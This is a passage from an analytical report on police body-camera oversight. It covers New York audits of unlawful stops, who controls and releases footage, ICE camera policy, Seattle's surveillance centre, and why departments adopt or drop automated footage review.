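In the first half of 2025, the department's audit section found 305 unlawful stops and passed them to the officers' commands. According to Denerstein, commanders gave instruction in 150 cases, took no action in 97, rejected the finding in 29, entered negative feedback in 21, and imposed command discipline, a formal penalty, in eight. In 2024, the section identified over 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches, which also led to eight command disciplines.

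The monitor concludes that training without discipline has not worked. Training may be the right response to an officer's first honest mistake, but it is harder to defend when the officer keeps repeating it.

Since January 2024 the department has also held ComplianceStat meetings, in which senior officials ask commanders to explain unlawful and unreported stops. The commanders of Brooklyn South attended in December 2024 and again in January 2025 after reviews of video found missing stop reports. Both times they had mostly responded with instruction or retraining. One sergeant had been removed as a team supervisor, partly over unreported stops, but was still working with his old team and had failed to report another stop, this time of three people.

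By the third meeting, in March 2025, reviewers found only two encounters, or 1%, with missing paperwork. Commanders had also begun to discipline officers with repeated problems and move them to other jobs, and one command had disbanded its team. But the same commanders returned for a fourth meeting in January 2026, having again failed to discipline such officers.

This episode fits the theory that officers respond to consequences. But it covers only one part of the city over a few months, and the reviewed periods lasted four weeks each. Repeated questioning by the department's top uniformed officer could have produced the improvement even without the discipline.

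The early intervention programme, which the court ordered in 2020, is supposed to act before discipline becomes necessary. It uses warning signs such as complaints to identify officers at risk, and a committee of executives then chooses a response. In May 2025 the department narrowed each monthly meeting to between five and ten officers and required a supervisor to take responsibility for each officer. Denerstein, the monitor, still found commanders excusing officers as "active" cops, and some meetings at which an officer had no mentor. Other officers had gone through training several times without improving. Denerstein doubts that the redesigned programme will change behaviour, and the department could not easily show that it does because it has not defined success.

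### The oversight chain with measured values

These figures can replace most of the invented values in the oversight chain, though several assumptions remain. The table follows an unlawful stop in 2025 through a supervisor's review to formal discipline.

| Step | Value | Basis and assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.96 | Measured for reported stops. Assumes officers film unlawful and unreported stops as reliably |
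| Kept and accessible | 1 | Assumed |
| Viewed | 0.82 | Share of stops with a report. Assumes a supervisor watches the video whenever there is one |
| Judged a breach | 0.09 | 1% flagged, divided by 11% unlawful. Assumes supervisors flagged no lawful stops |
| Acted on | 0.026 | Eight disciplines from the section's 305 findings. Assumes supervisors' findings lead to discipline as often |

The product is about 0.0019, which means about one in 530 unlawful stops would lead to a consequence. If instruction and negative feedback also count as consequences, the rate rises to about one in 24. Most of the assumptions favor the department, but the last could be wrong in either direction.

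In the invented example, almost nobody watched the footage, and fixing that would have helped most. New York already requires a supervisor to review every reported stop, and its weakest steps come afterwards. If officers reported every stop, perhaps because software found the missing ones, the chance of discipline would rise only from one in 530 to about one in 440. If supervisors instead found unlawful stops at the same rate as the audit section, the chance would rise to about one in 67. If commanders also disciplined officers in half of those cases, it would rise to more than one in four.

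The audit section provides a second route to discipline. If 5,500 unreported stops were 18% of the total, officers reported about 25,000 stops in 2025, or 12,500 in half a year. Supervisors who flagged 1% of these would have identified about 125, whereas the section found 305 by checking only a sample. Its audits led to discipline eight times in those six months, or for about one in 210 of the roughly 1,700 unlawful stops. Together, the two routes would lead to discipline for about one in 150 unlawful stops, assuming that unreported stops are unlawful as often as reported ones.

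### What has improved, and what might explain it

A department spokesperson told the New York Amsterdam News (2026) that reported stops had fallen from over 680,000 in 2011 to fewer than 30,000 in 2025. Adding 5,500 unreported stops to the 2025 figure would still leave a fall of about 95%. Even if a larger share of stops were unlawful now than in 2011, far fewer people would be stopped unlawfully.

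Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch also disbanded one of the department's three types of specialised unit, the Public Safety Teams, in November 2025, according to *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026). She kept the other two types and moved some of the disbanded teams' officers into one of them.

The department's audits show clearer improvement in the lawfulness of the remaining stops than the monitor's do. The department's audit section found that the share of commands with more than 85% of searches lawful rose from 31% to 54% between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, and the equivalent share for frisks rose from 39% to 71%. Over the same year, the monitor found that the lawful share rose from 89% to 91% for stops, 71% to 76% for frisks and 73% to 75% for searches. Denerstein considers these changes too small to support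 a statistical conclusion. The report describes the two sets of audits as generally aligned, but in the last quarter of 2025 the section found 11% of frisks unlawful and the monitor found 24%. Some of the improvement in the section's figures may therefore come from more lenient auditing.

In the New York audits, a second reviewer judges the same encounter as the supervisor, which tests whether the supervisor recognises misconduct on video. The camera trials did not test this, so they could not have revealed the problem with supervisors.

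But the audits have no comparison group, so they cannot show what caused any improvement in 2025. It could have come from the monitor's targets, the ComplianceStat meetings, or a change in which officers were making stops. The mix of stops in the sample also changed, because the last quarter included 55 extra stops by the Community Response Team. The audits also cannot show that lax supervision causes unlawful stops. Units that look aggressively for guns may attract both officers who take legal risks and supervisors who tolerate those risks. To test whether supervision matters, the department could randomly choose some of its 132 commands, have supervisors from elsewhere review their stops, and compare how lawful later stops were in those commands and the rest.

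## Case histories: who controls the footage

New York's auditors could compare supervisors' judgments with the video because the court monitor has direct access to the recordings. Most outsiders have to ask the police for footage. Once an officer uploads a recording, the department usually decides how long to keep it and who may watch it, within any limits that state law or a court sets.

### Decisions after upload

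| Decision | Who usually makes it | How places differ |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The officer who made the recording | In New York, the category determines how long the department keeps it |
| Deletion | The department, through its retention schedule | Chicago requires only 90 days unless someone flags the recording |
| Internal review | Supervisors and internal affairs | Chicago requires random checks as well as reviews of complaints and reported force |
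| Use in court | Police and prosecutors | The defence normally gets a copy once there is a criminal case |
| Civilian oversight | The department or the oversight body | New York's board requests video from the police, while Chicago's investigators can open it themselves |
| Viewing by families | Police or a judge | Kansas lets families view footage, while North Carolina lets the police choose which parts they see |
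| Public release | Police, a civilian watchdog or a judge | Some places set a deadline of days, and others set none |

Once the department has deleted a recording, any later decision about releasing it is irrelevant. Access through the courts also depends on a prosecution. If officers rough someone up and let them go without charge, there is no criminal case and so no defence lawyer who automatically receives the video.

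### How often the public sees a killing

The best-known count of released footage comes from ProPublica. Its reporters examined all 101 deaths at the hands of police in June 2022 listed by Mapping Police Violence, a research group. They chose a month far enough in the past that investigations should have ended. The deaths involved 131 agencies in 34 states, and the reporters confirmed that body camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year later, authorities or families had released footage of 33 of those 79 deaths (42%).

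The reporters requested the other 46 recordings. Agencies refused or did not reply in 26 cases, asked for a fee in 14, and handed over the video for free in six. Counting those six raises the share from 42% to 49%, and a requester willing to pay every fee could have reached 67%. The fees ranged from $19 in one Georgia county to nearly $16,000 in one Florida county. But the 42% includes videos that families released, so police volunteered a smaller share. Video may also have existed for some of the 22 deaths where the reporters could not confirm it, which would lower the share further.

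In 14 of the deaths, departments published video because a law or their own policy required it. Eleven departments refused to release video because an investigation was still open. Police in Savannah, Georgia, gave this reason for withholding video of the death of Saudi Arai Lee, whom an officer shot after Lee showed that he was carrying a gun. Lee's family had not seen the video either.

Departments that can decide whether to release footage can also choose which parts to show. After officers in Raleigh, North Carolina, killed Daniel Turcios following a traffic accident, the police released an edited video supporting their account that he had threatened them with a knife. They released the full video under public pressure. Dawn Blagrove, a lawyer who helps families get footage, told ProPublica that the full video showed officers chasing Turcios and killing him in front of his family.

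New York's first police killing recorded by a body camera followed a similar course. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) describes how officers shot Miguel Richards in his bedroom in 2017, after his landlord had asked them to check on him. A week later the department posted a compilation from four officers' cameras, and the commissioner praised the officers' restraint. Richards's father watched footage at the district attorney's office, disagreed with the commissioner, and later learned that the department had not released everything. A judge in the family's civil suit eventually found the officers' actions justified. The department may therefore have had a good case, but the public could not judge it from footage the department had selected.

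### Release rules and whether police follow them

The New York Police Department is supposed to release video within 30 days of a critical incident, such as a shooting. ProPublica found that the department had released video of only 64 of 380 incidents since adopting the policy, and had met the deadline twice. The department cited privacy, local laws and other policies. Because the department wrote the rule and decides on the exceptions, it loses little by missing the deadline.

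Chicago gives the decision to a civilian watchdog, which routinely releases video of shootings and other serious force within 60 days, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News as *ICE will release body camera video* (2026). That deadline is twice New York's, but it seems to produce far more disclosure. The comparison is rough because the two cities count different incidents and the AP did not publish a compliance rate for Chicago.

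A 2017 Pennsylvania law makes police video hard even to request. People must do so in person or by certified mail within 60 days of the incident, and police and prosecutors can withhold anything they consider evidence in an investigation. ProPublica counted at least 27 people killed by Philadelphia police after the city signed its camera contract in 2017, and found that the public had seen body camera video of two of the killings. The AP reported in 2026 that the department still very rarely released footage and had no policy on when to do so.

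North Carolina requires a court order to release footage to the public. Relatives can ask to view it without one, but they watch it at a police station, possibly with the officers involved in the killing in the room, and the police decide which parts they may legally see. A judge should in principle be more neutral than a police chief, but to get a court order a family has to find a lawyer and file a petition, often without knowing what the video shows. ProPublica found three killings in the state from June 2022 with unreleased video. Alabama copied the law almost word for word in 2023.

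A short deadline can work when somebody outside the police enforces it. Akron, Ohio, has a law requiring release within a week, and in 2022 the city published footage from eight officers at the shooting of Jayland Walker, which showed them shooting him 46 times in under ten seconds. Early release did not stop the case from reaching a grand jury, which declined to indict anyone, though it is hard to know whether the publicity affected the jurors.

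### Watching the video before writing the report

Police departments also control when the officer involved sees the recording. Many officers want to watch it before writing their report. They argue that memory is unreliable, especially after a violent encounter, and that people will treat an honest mistake as a lie. Opponents reply that a report written after viewing is no longer independent evidence. The dispute delayed body cameras in Seattle. According to POLICE Magazine, the department there wanted officers to watch the recording before writing their reports, but the federal monitor wanted the reports written first.

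Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, tested the officers' fear in two experiments with 1,580 people. In the first, 1,372 participants read a fictional report by an officer who had shot a man in the leg, believing the man had a knife. They saw no video. The researchers told a random half that the footage showed a knife and the rest that it did not. They also varied whether the officer had watched the footage before writing the report.

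When the report and the video conflicted, people trusted the officer's report much less, and 46% would have found him guilty at trial, compared with 18% when the two matched. The paper also wrongly gives the first group a 79% probability of choosing guilt. The odds of a guilty verdict were 3.86 times as high in that group, and 3.86 ÷ 4.86 gives 79%, but that calculation would be right only if the other group had been evenly split.

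A bigger problem is that the two groups received different facts about the shooting. People in the matching group learned that the video showed a knife, so they had better reason to think the man was dangerous. They may have been lenient for that reason rather than because the report was accurate.

The second experiment avoids this problem. All 208 participants watched the same six minutes of real footage, in which an officer hits a drunk man with a baton, and read a report mentioning a knife that the video did not show. The researchers told some participants that the report and video were consistent and told others that they were inconsistent. Being told they were inconsistent again lowered trust in the report, but it had no detectable effect on whether people wanted to charge or convict the officer. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a baton may have seemed less serious than a gun. The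 sample was also much smaller, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the two experiments give better evidence that inconsistencies damage trust than that they make people want to punish the officer.

Participants thought it much more reasonable for officers to write first. On a seven-point scale, they rated writing first 6.08 in the first experiment and 5.73 in the second, and watching first 4.22 and 3.63. In the first experiment, however, the order had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the officer. This leaves officers in an awkward position, because writing first will also produce more of the inconsistencies that people distrust.

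A department could have officers write a report, watch the video, and then add a separate note explaining any differences. This would preserve the original memory and still let officers correct mistakes. Anderson and colleagues did not test whether such a note would restore trust. But in their first experiment, about half the people told of an inconsistency thought the most likely explanation was that the officer really believed he had seen a knife, so they may be fairly receptive to an honest correction.

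### Limits on discipline and evaluation

A mismatch between the footage and an officer's account does not by itself prove that the officer lied. A chest-mounted camera can miss an object that the officer saw, or show one that he overlooked. Under the US Supreme Court's test for excessive force, courts consider how a reasonable officer at the scene would have acted, without the benefit of hindsight. Investigators who replay a half-second movement have to remember that the officer saw it only once. These limits matter most in shootings. They are a poor excuse for failing to act on footage of a long search or a string of insults, which reviewers can usually follow at normal speed.

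Departments can also limit the reasons supervisors may open a recording. If supervisors may watch video only after a complaint or a use of force, they will never see misconduct that nobody reports. But officers can reasonably object to a boss searching months of video for a pretext to punish someone he dislikes. Random selection, which Chicago uses for some reviews, protects against both problems because the supervisor does not choose whose video to watch.

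### Body cameras on federal immigration agents

The federal government's immigration crackdown in 2025 and 2026 made control of footage a national issue. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, began testing body cameras in 2021 and had distributed 1,400 by 2024. President Trump then rescinded an order requiring federal agencies to use them. According to MPR News, ICE bought no more cameras in 2025, even though Congress gave it $75 billion that year.

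Courts and Congress had limited success in changing this. In October 2025 a judge in Chicago ordered agents to activate their cameras if they had them, but an appeals court overturned the order (Michigan Public, 2026). The House passed a bill that provided $20 million for cameras but did not require agents to use them, and the funding became law in April 2026.

In January, federal agents killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. Jonathan Ross, the ICE agent who shot Renee Good on January 7, was filming on his own phone. Reason (2026) notes that the video does not show what was happening when he fired. The Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agents who shot Alex Pretti later that month did have body cameras. The head of CBP told Congress in February that the agency would publish the video "when it's appropriate", but as of August it had not.

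ICE officers without cameras then killed two more people in July 2026, one in Houston and one in Maine. The day after the Maine shooting, ICE placed the first of two camera orders with Axon, together worth $30.9 million. CBS News' *Every ICE arrest team will now have an agent* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE and CBP, promised at least one camera on every arrest team. By September, ICE said it had enough cameras (Bustillo, 2026, *ICE says it has enough body cameras now*). One camera per team should record most encounters, but only from a single angle, which another agent may block.

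ICE's own directive of February 2025 governs what happens to the footage. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, agents must activate their cameras at the start of an enforcement operation and explain in writing if they do not, with exceptions for operational security and sensitive techniques. After a death or serious injury, a committee of senior ICE officials and lawyers reviews the video and recommends whether to release it quickly, ideally within 72 hours. ICE will do so only if it considers release in the "best interests of the agency". The director can withhold video indefinitely in "specific and compelling circumstances", which the policy does not define. Any video ICE releases must hide the officers' faces, names and badge numbers.

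The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that ICE objected to the AP's description of this policy and said it was committed to transparency. The "best interests" test applies specifically to quick release, so footage that ICE withholds at first might still come out in a lawsuit. But people can come to accept the first account in the months before that happens.

White House border czar Tom Homan said in July that body cameras exonerate agents more often than they show wrongdoing. He could be right, but if the agency chooses which videos to release, the public would get that impression either way. Suppose agents record 100 shootings and the video supports the agent in half of them. If the agency releases 90% of the favourable videos and 20% of the others, the public sees 45 videos that support the agent and ten that do not, a ratio of more than four to one.

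Footage that an agency did not control has sometimes contradicted the agency's account. After a Border Patrol agent shot a Venezuelan man in the leg in Minneapolis, the department announced within hours that attackers had ambushed its officer. FOX 9 reports that third-party surveillance video later contradicted two agents' testimony, and the government dropped assault charges against the man. In October 2026, after ICE agents shot Oscar Belgal in the Bronx, New York's police released their own body camera video, which did not capture the shooting. *NYPD Releases ICE Shooting Bodycam Footage* (Wang, 2026) reports growing calls for ICE to release its recordings.

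The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that body cameras without good rules can be worse than none, because agencies can use the footage as they like. That seems too pessimistic, since the ACLU also acknowledges that recordings have saved people from charges based on agents' lies, and a recording that the agency withholds may still reach a judge. In the Houston and Maine shootings, the agents had no body cameras, so there was no body camera footage for anyone to obtain.

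### Seattle's Real Time Crime Center

Police also hold a growing amount of video of the public that is unrelated to overseeing officers. Seattle's Real Time Crime Center, which opened in 2025, gives police access to more than 500 street, traffic and private cameras. Owners of about 900 more have offered to share footage on request. Police use Axon's Fusus system to view the feeds, combine them with police databases and search them for objects. A test search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt returned a pigeon, according to *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026).

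The city has had trouble keeping track of this network. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) describes two city reports from that autumn. The reports found that the centre was streaming traffic cameras without authorisation, that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data, and that private cameras lacked safeguards.

On November 9, 2026, the Policing Project at New York University published an audit that Mayor Katie Wilson had commissioned. KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026) reports that the auditors made 19 recommendations but took no position on whether the centre should expand. They wanted written rules on retention and access because some protections rested on informal practice. FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026) adds that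 the system did not log some AI searches. Without a log, nobody can later check whether an officer was searching for a suspect or a former partner.

The most contested recommendation would require police to get a warrant before searching recorded footage to track a person's past movements. Officers could still check cameras at a crime scene or follow a gunman in real time. Wilson approved the expansion the next day without adopting this rule, saying that the police do not use the centre that way. Barnett's account of the audit describes officers using it that way, but a police spokesman denied this and said that following someone from camera to camera would be cumbersome. If the police never do this, the rule would not affect their work now, but it would start to matter once better software made tracking easy.

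The evidence that the centre solves crimes is weak. The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) reports that, across 220,000 responses to emergency calls, officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when the centre's analysts helped. But analysts may join the calls where an arrest is already likely, such as those with a suspect still nearby. The department also credited the centre with assisting in 17 homicide cases in 2025, ten of which it closed. Barnett's *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* reports that the auditors objected to this count because it includes any action by an analyst, even checking a camera that showed nothing useful. The expansion has already begun, but a separate effectiveness study by the city's Inspector General and the University of Pennsylvania is not due until early 2027.

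The auditors also warned that federal agencies could get footage with a subpoena, or even an anonymous public records request. Wilson promised to shut the cameras down for at least 60 days if the city received a demand it could not legally refuse. That would protect people from future filming but not from recordings the city already holds. Deleting footage sooner would help more, and the audit recommends ending the practice of keeping some of it indefinitely in Axon's system.

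### Taking control away from the police

As a more general solution, the 2025 civil liberties evaluation of Truleo also proposes treating body camera footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public, not the police, so that researchers and oversight bodies could use it too. Body cameras have produced perhaps the largest collection of data on policing, but the evaluation argues that departments increasingly use them to investigate the public rather than to improve police conduct. According to the evaluation, AI review will probably achieve little for accountability while the police alone control the recordings.

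New York's audits support this argument, because only reviewers with their own access to the video could show how many supervisor-approved stops were unlawful.

Publicly owned footage need not be published. Body cameras film the inside of people's homes, victims of domestic violence, and people in mental health crises. Police in Topeka, Kansas, killed Christopher Kelley, a Marine veteran, during such a crisis. His family wants the public to see the footage because they think this would prevent similar deaths, but another family might find publication unbearable. If anyone could request any footage, immigration agents and stalkers could use it as easily as journalists could. The auditors in Seattle found a similar risk.

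Fair trials also require some limits on releasing footage. Witnesses who have seen a video can adjust their accounts, and jurors may form a view before they hear any evidence. These are good reasons to delay release for a while, but less convincing reasons to withhold video more than a year after a death or to keep it from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

Part of the expense is redaction, since someone has to go through each recording and hide bystanders' faces. An independent custodian would also need its own staff and storage. A city could avoid much of this cost by leaving the files on the existing system and giving an outside body its own login, a record of every search and deletion, and the power to release video of deaths. Chicago already has parts of this arrangement.

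How long to keep footage is harder to settle, because one person in a video may need it for a late complaint while another wants the police to delete it quickly. An outside body could reduce the conflict by keeping all recordings of force, stops and searches for several years, along with a sealed random sample of the rest for auditors. It could let the police delete everything else quickly.

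## Case histories: how monitoring tools are adopted, changed and dropped

An outside body with its own login still depends on the police to keep using the cameras. Departments sometimes drop monitoring tools, and officers sometimes disable them. The tools that last are often used for purposes that nobody mentioned when the department bought them.

### Dashboard cameras

In the late 1960s the Connecticut State Police tried to put a video camera in a patrol car. According to a history by the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), the camera took up the passenger side of the front seat and the recorder filled the back. Smaller equipment made the idea practical in the 1980s, when the aim was mainly to film drivers. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving bought cameras for police because video of roadside sobriety tests helped to win convictions. In the 1990s officers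 also used video to convince jurors that drug couriers had agreed to a search.

Around 1999, state police forces faced accusations of racial profiling, and officers' own conduct became a reason to buy cameras. Assaults on officers were also rising. From 2000 the US Justice Department gave state forces more than $21 million for cameras, and within about three years the number of cameras in state police cars rose from 3,400 to 17,500. The IACP says the share of patrol cars with cameras rose from 11% to 72%, but its survey counted 31,498 patrol vehicles, which would make the later figure about 56%. The grants paid for 5,043 of the cameras, so most of the money came from elsewhere.

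Some officers feared that supervisors would use the cameras to watch them, and only 7% of the forces asked officers and middle managers for their views beforehand. Experience seems to have reassured many of these officers. In the IACP's survey, 2,244 officers answered a question about complaints investigated with video, reporting that investigators had cleared the officer in 93% of cases and upheld the complaint in 5%. Supervisors said that at least half of complainants withdrew their complaints once they learned there was a recording.

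Officers understandably came to like the cameras, but the 93% figure is weak evidence of how many complaints were false. Officers were reporting their own results, and the survey would have missed anyone who had lost their job over a complaint. The figure also needs to be compared with results for complaints that had no video. Some people may withdraw a justified complaint because the recording makes them nervous. In an IACP survey of 900 members of the public, 48% said a camera would make them less likely to complain and 34% said more likely.

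The officers' survey also contains a little early evidence on deterrence. Only a fifth of officers said the camera had made them more courteous and professional, but those who believed their department periodically reviewed the tapes were more likely to say they had become more courteous. This is only a correlation between self-reports, but it is what deterrence theory would predict.

### Body cameras after Ferguson

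Manufacturers at first struggled to sell body cameras to American police. Police Chief Magazine's *Body-Worn Cameras Then and Now* (2025) attributes their later success to a series of highly publicised killings by police. As late as 2013, almost no large US city used the cameras, according to the Police Executive Research Forum's *Body-Worn Cameras A Decade Later* (2023). In August 2014 an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a Black 18-year-old. Witnesses disagreed about what had happened, and no video showed the shooting.

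That December, the White House's *It's Not Just a Ferguson Problem, It's an American Problem* (2014) proposed spending $75 million over three years to help buy 50,000 cameras and the storage for them, with state and local governments matching that amount. The federal share was $1,500 per camera, for a total of $3,000. Williams and colleagues later put the cost at $3,219 per camera per year, so the combined money would have covered roughly the first year and left cities to pay for later years.

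By 2016, 47% of state and local agencies had acquired body cameras, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Body-Worn Cameras Acquired by Nearly Half of State and Local Law Enforcement*. Among local departments that had acquired them, about 60% had fully deployed them that year. Public protest had created the demand for cameras, but agencies bought them mainly to make officers safer, improve evidence, and reduce complaints and liability.

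Many unions could support cameras on those terms. In Police Magazine's *L.A. Police Union Supports On-Body Cameras*, the Los Angeles officers' union argued that complete, unedited video was the best evidence against invented stories of abuse. Unions have also tried to limit what managers can do with the recordings. Philadelphia's policy bars the department from disciplining officers over what supervisors find in spot checks, so misconduct discovered only that way leads to no discipline. Hans Menos, a former head of the city's civilian oversight body, told ProPublica that the police union had pushed for the rule.

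Most American police departments now seem to use body-worn cameras. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91.6% of 699 agencies had them in 2025. Only 28% of the agencies contacted replied, and those with cameras were probably more willing to answer, so the true share may be lower. Among agencies with cameras, 97.6% agreed that the cameras protect officers from unwarranted complaints, while 66.9% agreed that they help to identify misconduct that might otherwise be missed. Cost is the main threat to these programmes, and 70% of agencies worry about paying to store and manage the footage.

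Federal immigration agencies have been slower to adopt body cameras, but publicised killings prompted promises from them too. After the Minneapolis shootings in January 2026, Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, pledged to deploy cameras nationwide "as funding is available" (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026, *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty*).

### The missing antennas in Los Angeles

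In Los Angeles, some police officers seem to have found a way to overrule their department's decision to use dashboard cameras, even after it had installed them. The cameras were supposed to guard against racial profiling, and they had helped the department persuade federal authorities that it could monitor itself. A judge released the department from Justice Department oversight in 2013.

That summer, an internal inspection found that about half of the roughly 80 patrol cars in the Southeast Division were missing small antennas that help record officers' voices. At least ten more cars in nearby divisions had lost theirs. The cameras still worked, but the Los Angeles Times' *Police Commission calls for public airing of LAPD tampering case* reports that removing an antenna cut the voice recording range by up to a third. An officer who walked away from the car could therefore drop out of the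 recording sooner.

Chief Charlie Beck decided not to investigate who had removed them. According to Police1, he thought it would be difficult or impossible to find out because the cars changed hands so often. That would better explain a failed investigation than a decision not to investigate, given that the problem affected about 40 cars in one division. Instead, Beck ordered checks at the start and end of each shift and had officers warned. In September he privately told the president of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, about the removals.

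The other commissioners found out only the following February, after noticing gaps in the recordings of a police shooting. The Associated Press (2014) reported that Beck and his aides apologised in April. A later audit found missing or broken antennas on dozens of the transmitters that officers wear on their belts, and the department opened an investigation into possible sabotage.

The new checks were also unreliable. For the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Video Recordings of Arrestee Transports, Southeast Area* (2014), investigators watched every recording of Southeast officers transporting arrestees over five days in March 2014 and read the officers' 40 daily activity reports. Eleven of the reports gave no sign that anyone had inspected the antennas as ordered.

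The review also found that intact recordings got little attention. In 2010 a commander had promised that staff would regularly watch rear-seat video to check that passengers wore seatbelts. Nobody in Southeast had done so before the review, which found 13 of 49 rear-seat passengers unbelted. In one recording, the investigators saw a sergeant use force on a handcuffed woman who had kicked out a car window. The sergeant had not reported using force.

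### Seattle cancels automated review

Seattle's police department began using Truleo in 2021, and its director of analytics and research thought the software was promising enough to continue. The city council refused to fund it, so the department paid from its discretionary budget. The department renewed the contract for two years at $400,000 on January 15, 2023, and cancelled it on February 7.

Meanwhile, an Axios article on January 30 and a GeekWire article on February 3 had made the software public. Mike Solan, the president of the Seattle Police Officers Guild, said the union had not known about it and accused the department of spying on officers and breaking its collective bargaining agreement. The ACLU of Washington objected that body cameras record a great deal about people not suspected of a crime, and that police could use the analysis for surveillance. It welcomed the cancellation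 in Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, replied that the software focused on officers' language and could help prevent violence by finding problems early.

The department blamed labour concerns and the council's apparent lack of interest, and said that the articles had mischaracterised the project. Carter, in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, reports that members of the city's oversight bodies asked whether the cancellation had anything to do with a phone call recorded by a body camera on January 23. In the call, Daniel Auderer, the union's vice president, laughed with Solan on the line about a young woman whom another officer had struck and killed with a patrol car, and said she had "limited value". The oversight members raised the question when the recording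 became public months later. The ACLU, despite its earlier objections, also found the timing troubling.

The articles are a simpler explanation for the cancellation than the recording, though the timing is suspicious. An employee alerted the department's lawyers to the recording only months after the cancellation, so the officials who ended the contract may not have known about it. Auderer and Solan knew about the call, and Auderer noticed at the end that his camera was on. That would give the union's leaders a motive to oppose the software, but so would learning from the news that their employer had been analysing their conversations for two years.

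The department had spent $220,500 on the contract and had not recovered the money by March. It is unclear whether the department has used similar software since. Vallejo, California, also cancelled its Truleo contract after a backlash from the police union, according to ProPublica.

### Aurora lets its contract lapse

Aurora had a stronger reason to want automated review. After the death of Elijah McClain, a Black man, in police custody in 2019, the city accepted a consent decree with 70 requirements for its police and fire departments. Axios' *Aurora police struggle to overhaul problems* (2022) reports that an early review found them complying with about a quarter of the requirements. City attorneys argued that Truleo would help the police comply sooner.

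The interim police chief, Art Acevedo, also supported the purchase, saying that the city paid to collect huge amounts of video and should work just as hard at analysing it. Acevedo had worked for Truleo, but discussions about the contract started before he arrived, according to CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*. The council approved the $250,000 contract in March 2023, although one member, Juan Marcano, had several questions for city staff, as The Denver Gazette's *Aurora looks to AI to monitor police behavior* reports. The ACLU's Colorado branch raised much the same concerns about privacy and surveillance as its counterpart in Seattle, according to Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video*.

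Aurora chose not to renew the contract when it ended a year later, months before the public learned of the 57% fall in unprofessional language. The Denver Post's account gave no reason for the decision. The city may have objected to the price, lost interest or had a complaint about the product. There is no good evidence that the officers' union blocked the renewal. It is unclear whether Aurora has since resumed automated review.

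New York's police also signed up for a Truleo pilot in October 2023, Tassone told ProPublica. Its outcome is unclear. The New York project that used transcripts to look for unreported stops was separate. A federal court had approved it, which made it harder for the department to drop quietly.

### Continuous recording in São Paulo

The military police of São Paulo state, in Brazil, tried to take the decision to record away from officers. The body cameras they introduced in 2020 and 2021 filmed the whole shift, and pressing a button added sound and a better picture. In 2022 researchers at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and think tank, estimated that the cameras had reduced killings by police by 57% in the areas where officers wore them.

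This study compared areas without randomly assigning them, and the police were taking other steps to reduce killings at the time, so the estimate could include some of the effect of those steps. But it is consistent with the pooled trials, in which use of force fell more where officers had little choice about whether to record.

Tarcísio de Freitas, who had criticised the cameras while campaigning for governor, took office in 2023. Killings by the state's police rose sharply over the next two years, even though thousands of officers still wore cameras that recorded continuously. The cameras may still have prevented some deaths, but they were not enough to keep the number low under new political leadership.

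In 2024 the state contracted for new cameras that record when an officer or a control room activates them. Public defenders challenged the change. That December the chief justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, Luís Roberto Barroso, ordered the state to keep recording continuously until it could show that the new method worked. In May 2025 he approved a settlement that allowed activation on demand, with remote and automatic activation as safeguards. How much control the settlement returns to officers depends on how reliably the automatic system works.

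### Why some tools last

Most American departments kept their cameras partly because the footage was useful to people who might have opposed them. It gave prosecutors evidence and officers a defence against complaints. Automated review offers officers less, though it does occasionally send them an email of praise. Only 20 of the agencies in Henry and colleagues' survey, about 3%, had adopted it. A department that cancels the software loses very little, because it keeps its cameras and its evidence.

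Seattle is weak evidence that police drop these tools because they work, since reporters are more likely to cover a collapsed contract than a quiet renewal. Truleo said it had about 30 police customers in early 2024. ProPublica identified at least two departments that had cancelled after union opposition, though those two may be unusual.

Cost, privacy and bargaining rights could also explain much of what happened. A union can accept monitoring in principle and still object when managers introduce it without negotiating. If bargaining was the main problem in Seattle, the union should accept the software once the two sides agree on how supervisors may use the results. Resistance to oversight would be a more convincing explanation if the union still refused after winning reasonable protections against arbitrary discipline.

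Secrecy makes these explanations harder to test. Tassone told ProPublica that most departments using Truleo would not publish the software's findings, because of pressure from both unions and police managers. Alameda, California, did release some findings. Elsewhere, a city council deciding whether to renew a contract may have little information beyond the price and the vendor's claims.

### From watching officers to identifying the public

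Camera makers have been adding functions that have little to do with checking officers. In June 2026, Winnipeg's police began a six-month pilot with 40 cameras that Axon supplied on a free trial (Winnipeg Free Press, *Winnipeg police to launch body camera program next week*, 2026). The police said the pilot would help ensure accountability and secure evidence. By late August they were adding software that translates more than 50 languages (Winnipeg Free Press, *AI translator coming to Winnipeg police body cams*, 2026). In Alberta and British Columbia, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police are testing Axon's Draft One, which uses body camera recordings to write police reports. This pilot covers everything from traffic tickets to serious offences, but not murder and other major crimes (Baig, *This is herculean*, 2026).

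These tools may well be useful. A translator could help an officer explain a stop to someone who speaks no English. But each new function gives the department another reason to keep the cameras and pay the vendor, whether or not supervisors ever review the footage for misconduct.

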